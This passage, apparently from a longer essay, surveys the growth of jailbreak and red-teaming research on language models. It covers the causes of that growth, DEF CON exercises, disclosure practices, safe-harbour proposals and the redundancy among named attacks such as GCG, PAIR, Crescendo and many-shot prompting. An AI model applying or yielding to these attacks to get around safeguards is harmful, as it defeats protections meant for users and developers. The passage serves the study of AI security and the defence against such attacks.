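More than four fifths of the papers mentioned a jailbreak, but the category is broader than usual because it includes some attacks that make an AI agent misuse its tools.

The other review, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), starts a year earlier. It reports 376 publications on automated red teaming in 2022, 569 in 2023, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025. These figures are a poor measure of jailbreak research because the researchers searched five databases for computer science papers containing any one of 19 terms, including "automated", "algorithmic" and "profanity". They also accepted only open-access papers in English and left out arXiv, where most jailbreak papers first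 appeared.

The yearly totals also show only how a limited sample was spread over the years. The searches returned more than 1.3 million records, and Srivastava and colleagues kept 4,340 of them, between 500 and 1,000 from each database. The four yearly totals add up to exactly that number, so the drop in 2025 may only reflect which records the databases ranked highest. When the researchers searched titles, keywords and abstracts for particular approaches, they found only 25 mentions of obfuscated prompts, role play or personas.

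### ChatGPT and the rival explanations

The simplest explanation for the growth is that companies released chatbots that anyone could use and that refused some requests. An attacker needed only ordinary language and could see at once whether the chatbot had complied. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Users posted jailbreaks within hours of ChatGPT's release, the first papers followed within months, and the count by Iyer and colleagues jumped in the second half of 2023. No comparable field grew up around the 2019 attack on GPT-2, but GPT-2 had no safety training and far fewer users than ChatGPT, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

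A rival explanation is that research on language models in general was growing quickly. Research on attacks would have grown a great deal even if its share of this work had stayed the same. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected almost 250,000 papers published between January 2022 and March 2025 from arXiv and leading conferences. They used a Llama model to identify papers about language models and papers about the models' limitations. By late 2024, more than 75% of the conference papers, most of which came from language-processing conferences, and just over 30% of the arXiv papers were about language models.

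The field also grew as a share of language model research. In 2023 the proportion of arXiv's language model papers that dealt with security risks increased by 163%. Iyer and colleagues found 45 attack papers from 2023 and 194 from 2024, while the number of arXiv papers containing keywords about language models roughly doubled. Some of that difference comes from poor coverage of early attack papers.

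Neither the boom nor the appeal of beating a refusal fully explains the field's growth. The share of papers on hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, grew by 223% in the same year. Hallucination involves no refusal, so a topic could grow this fast without that appeal. Public use of chatbots seems to have drawn attention to many of their faults at once. The appeal of beating a refusal may still explain why so many people interested in security chose to study jailbreaks.

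The figures from Kostikova and colleagues allow a rough division of the growth. Between 2022 and early 2025, language model papers grew nearly eightfold as a share of the arXiv papers, and papers on the models' limitations grew about 28-fold. Security went from about 9% to 11% of the papers on limitations. If both growth figures describe shares of all papers, as they seem to, security papers grew by a factor of about

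$$8 \times 3.5 \times 1.2 \approx 34.$$

The 8 represents the general boom in language model research, the 3.5 represents the growing interest in the models' limitations, and the 1.2 represents the shift towards security within that work. The security category also includes subjects other than jailbreaks, such as hidden backdoors in models, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that the boom contributed more than any special interest in attacks. But ChatGPT probably helped cause the boom too, since the share of papers about language models began to rise steeply in early 2023.

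Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that most independent safety testing used either Meta's models, such as Llama 2, or OpenAI's, such as ChatGPT. Researchers chose Llama because its open weights let them run it on their own computers, where no company could close their accounts. They chose OpenAI's models because these were capable, widely used and easy to access through an API.

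Llama 2 and GCG both appeared in July 2023, and security papers in arXiv's machine learning category rose sharply late that year. About four in ten of the papers that Iyer and colleagues collected mention GCG. This is good evidence that open weights shaped the field. Open weights were probably not enough to start it, though, because GPT-2's weights had been public since 2019. GCG also attracted much of its attention because it worked on ChatGPT, whose weights were private.

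Some researchers moved to the field from work on image classification. Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking image-classifier defences, worked on the June 2023 tests of text attacks and the GCG paper. Adaptive attacks, adversarial training and the random changes used by SmoothLLM all have precedents in image research. These precedents don't show how many researchers moved, because newcomers could learn the methods from papers.

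Sorting the papers by target, type of access and author would help separate these causes. If open weights drove the growth, most of the increase should have come after Vicuna and Llama 2 appeared, in papers that used gradients. If image researchers drove it, the early authors should have worked on image classifiers before, and research on those classifiers should have slowed as they moved to language models. If public chatbots drove it, black-box attacks should have risen first, and researchers in countries without access to ChatGPT should have started later. None of the three reviews includes these comparisons. On present evidence, ChatGPT's release best explains when the growth began, while the general boom accounts for much of its size.

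### Companies, contests and governments

Companies soon had commercial reasons to employ attackers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's red team learned from testing more than 100 products. The team concluded that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system and that human testers remain crucial. Its members included Mark Russinovich, who had helped develop the Crescendo attack.

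Developers were slower to accept jailbreaks in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bounties for security research by March 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues, but developers' rules still generally prohibited jailbreaking. Anthropic later offered a bounty for breaking its classifiers.

The largest public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The event grew out of a partnership with the White House, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security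 Vulnerabilities* that the organisers shared the data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus.

Reporters drew different lessons from the event. CyberScoop wrote that it had exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of models on the market. ITPro Today, covering the organisers' results, said that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into factual errors. Judges accepted 76% of the submissions that claimed to show faulty mathematics, 61% of those on false geography and 45% of those on false legal information. These figures don't measure how often the chatbots failed, because contestants submitted only 2,702 attempts, presumably the ones they thought had worked, after exchanging more than 165,000 messages with the chatbots.

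The 2024 event was smaller and closer to ordinary security work. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers examined a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. They earned money by showing that the public needed more information in its documentation about the model's purpose, capabilities or hazards. A panel that included OLMo's safety staff judged each claim. Participants used Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Safety Institute. CSET notes that the organisers had moved from collecting single prompts that worked on several models to practising how to report flaws in one model.

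In October 2023 President Biden gave red teaming official standing in an executive order on AI, which defined it as structured testing for flaws and told federal agencies to write guidelines for it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) counted eight mentions of the term in the order but objected that the definition didn't specify which flaws testers should look for, who should take part, what resources they needed or how they should report the results. They compared six exercises, including DeepMind's 2022 study and the first DEF CON event, and found that the goals and methods varied widely. They argued that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

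Red teaming is vaguely defined, which is a serious objection to using it as a basis for regulation. The vagueness was probably convenient for researchers, because almost any new attack could count as a contribution to safety. Biden's executive order can't have started the growth, since papers were already multiplying when he signed it. The growth didn't depend on the order either. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Iyer and colleagues' collection contains 50% more papers from the next six months than from the previous six.

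Researchers could publish jailbreak papers at both machine learning conferences, which accepted Wei and colleagues' paper and HarmBench, and security conferences, which accepted GPTFuzzer and Crescendo. Workshops were another outlet, and DeepInception appeared at one on safe generative AI in 2024.

Surveys helped newcomers make sense of this research. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 129 papers and said that earlier surveys covered too few attacks and sorted them too coarsely. It traced the attacks to four sources: a model's tendency to continue text, its ability to follow instructions and to generalise to unfamiliar kinds of input, and an attacker's power to alter the model directly. The first three are close to the explanations Wei and colleagues gave in 2023. Each new survey also tended to introduce its own categories, so the surveys did not settle on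 common names for the attacks.

### Whom to warn and what to publish

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing. The company can use that time to repair it. Jailbreak researchers had no agreed procedure, and their choices varied:

- Zou and colleagues warned four companies about GCG, then published the method and the code.
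- Wei and colleagues explained the ideas behind their attacks but withheld their strongest prompts.
- Shen and colleagues notified five organisations about the jailbreaks they had collected, and heard back from one.

Companies were no more consistent about what they published. Organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared. Anthropic released the attacks from its 2022 study but withheld the details of its later tests on national security risks.

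Reporting a jailbreak privately is less useful than reporting an ordinary software bug privately, because a company may block the reported prompts without repairing the underlying weakness, as OpenAI did for Kang and colleagues. Withholding a prompt gives limited protection once a paper has explained the idea, because other researchers or attackers can write their own. Withholding it also makes the result harder to check, which is why JailbreakBench made attack prompts public. Publishing an exact prompt can also help defenders, because small detectors proved good at recognising fixed templates. The case for secrecy is stronger when the model's reply itself contains dangerous information.

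Longpre and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that some researchers shared findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of their work. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect them, so outsiders can't check how common these account losses were.

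Researchers asked companies for two commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow published rules for reporting flaws. Companies had possible grounds to sue under two American laws, one against unauthorised use of computers and one against breaking technical protections on copyrighted material. The second was a technical safe harbour, a promise to try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and to offer an appeal when they did. Universities or other trusted bodies could decide who qualified, so that companies couldn't favour friendly researchers.

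Criminals might call themselves researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues answered that protection would depend on what a person had done, judged afterwards, and would not cover anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules. Judging conduct afterwards works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to suspend someone while the suspicious messages are still arriving. The proposal also couldn't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which only governments can rule out.

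The group had an interest in the outcome, since it included Patrick Chao, Alexander Robey, Zheng-Xin Yong and Daniel Kang, who had all published jailbreak research. The group's account of researchers' fears came from informal discussions with colleagues, and they acknowledged that it left out people whom the rules had deterred altogether. In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear.

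### New attacks and new weaknesses

Longpre and colleagues also noticed that many researchers waited to see what others got away with, then did something similar. Some chose milder attacks to avoid trouble. Both habits would produce many similar papers.

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando complained that jailbreak research had come to resemble the contest over ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures on which researchers competed for years to raise their scores. Researchers already knew that role play could defeat safety training, so another fictional scenario with a slightly higher success rate taught them little. Rando wanted papers to reveal unknown weaknesses. Colleagues replied that even small advances train new researchers and add to shared knowledge. A stronger reply is that each new attack exposes a gap that earlier defences had missed.

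The number of named attacks makes the field look more varied than it is. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names in 376 papers. After merging such duplicates, they had 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted 2,360 of them into 401 types, or about six per type. They counted 67 attacks as forms of GCG and 57 as forms of the repeated rewriting that PAIR uses. The number of types depends on how finely they divided the attacks, and two experts who independently sorted a sample chose the same type only 70% of the time. Still, the clusters around GCG and PAIR are what we would expect if Rando's complaint is right.

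The falling share of attacks presented as new is weaker evidence. It fell from 27% in late 2023 to 15% in late 2024, but later papers had more existing attacks to mention. The average number of new attacks per paper fell less, from 1.6 to 1.2, and had recovered to 1.4 by early 2026. Both measures also rely mostly on the papers' own claims of novelty, so a small change to GCG can count as new even if it exposes no new weakness.

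In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly. They broke known jailbreaks down into a small set of basic skills and found that they could accurately reconstruct unfamiliar attacks from the same set. Models trained on varied combinations of these skills also resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks well. Both results suggest that most new attacks did not rely on new weaknesses. But a new combination of known skills can still matter to a defender, as Wei and colleagues' results had shown.

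Benchmarks were similarly concentrated on a few kinds of attack. Iyer and colleagues classified attacks by four aims and six methods, which gives 24 combinations. HarmBench and two benchmarks for prompt injection, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together covered at most six, and adding AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT did not raise that number. None of the six benchmarks tested attacks that disrupt a service, such as OverThink, which made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly.

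However, the six covered combinations contain about 80% of the attack types, so the benchmarks did test the kinds of attack that researchers studied most. OverThink isn't a jailbreak, so a jailbreak benchmark has no particular reason to include it. The grid is also rough. It marks InjecAgent and AgentDojo as testing information theft through injected text, a combination for which Iyer and colleagues listed no attack types. Their audit supports the charge that security researchers crowded into one area, but it can't show how many of the jailbreaks in that area were redundant.

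The reply to Rando is most convincing for attacks that defeated a defence in a way its designers had not tested, such as many-shot prompts and the multi-turn conversations that got past circuit breakers. Such attacks are a small minority of the 1,350 jailbreaks that Iyer and colleagues counted. Variants can also be useful for testing whether a company has fixed a weakness or only blocked one wording, as GPTFuzzer did with Llama 2.

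The share of distinct attacks meant to get harmful text past safety training fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026. Over the same period, the share that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%, as developers connected models to email, files and other software.
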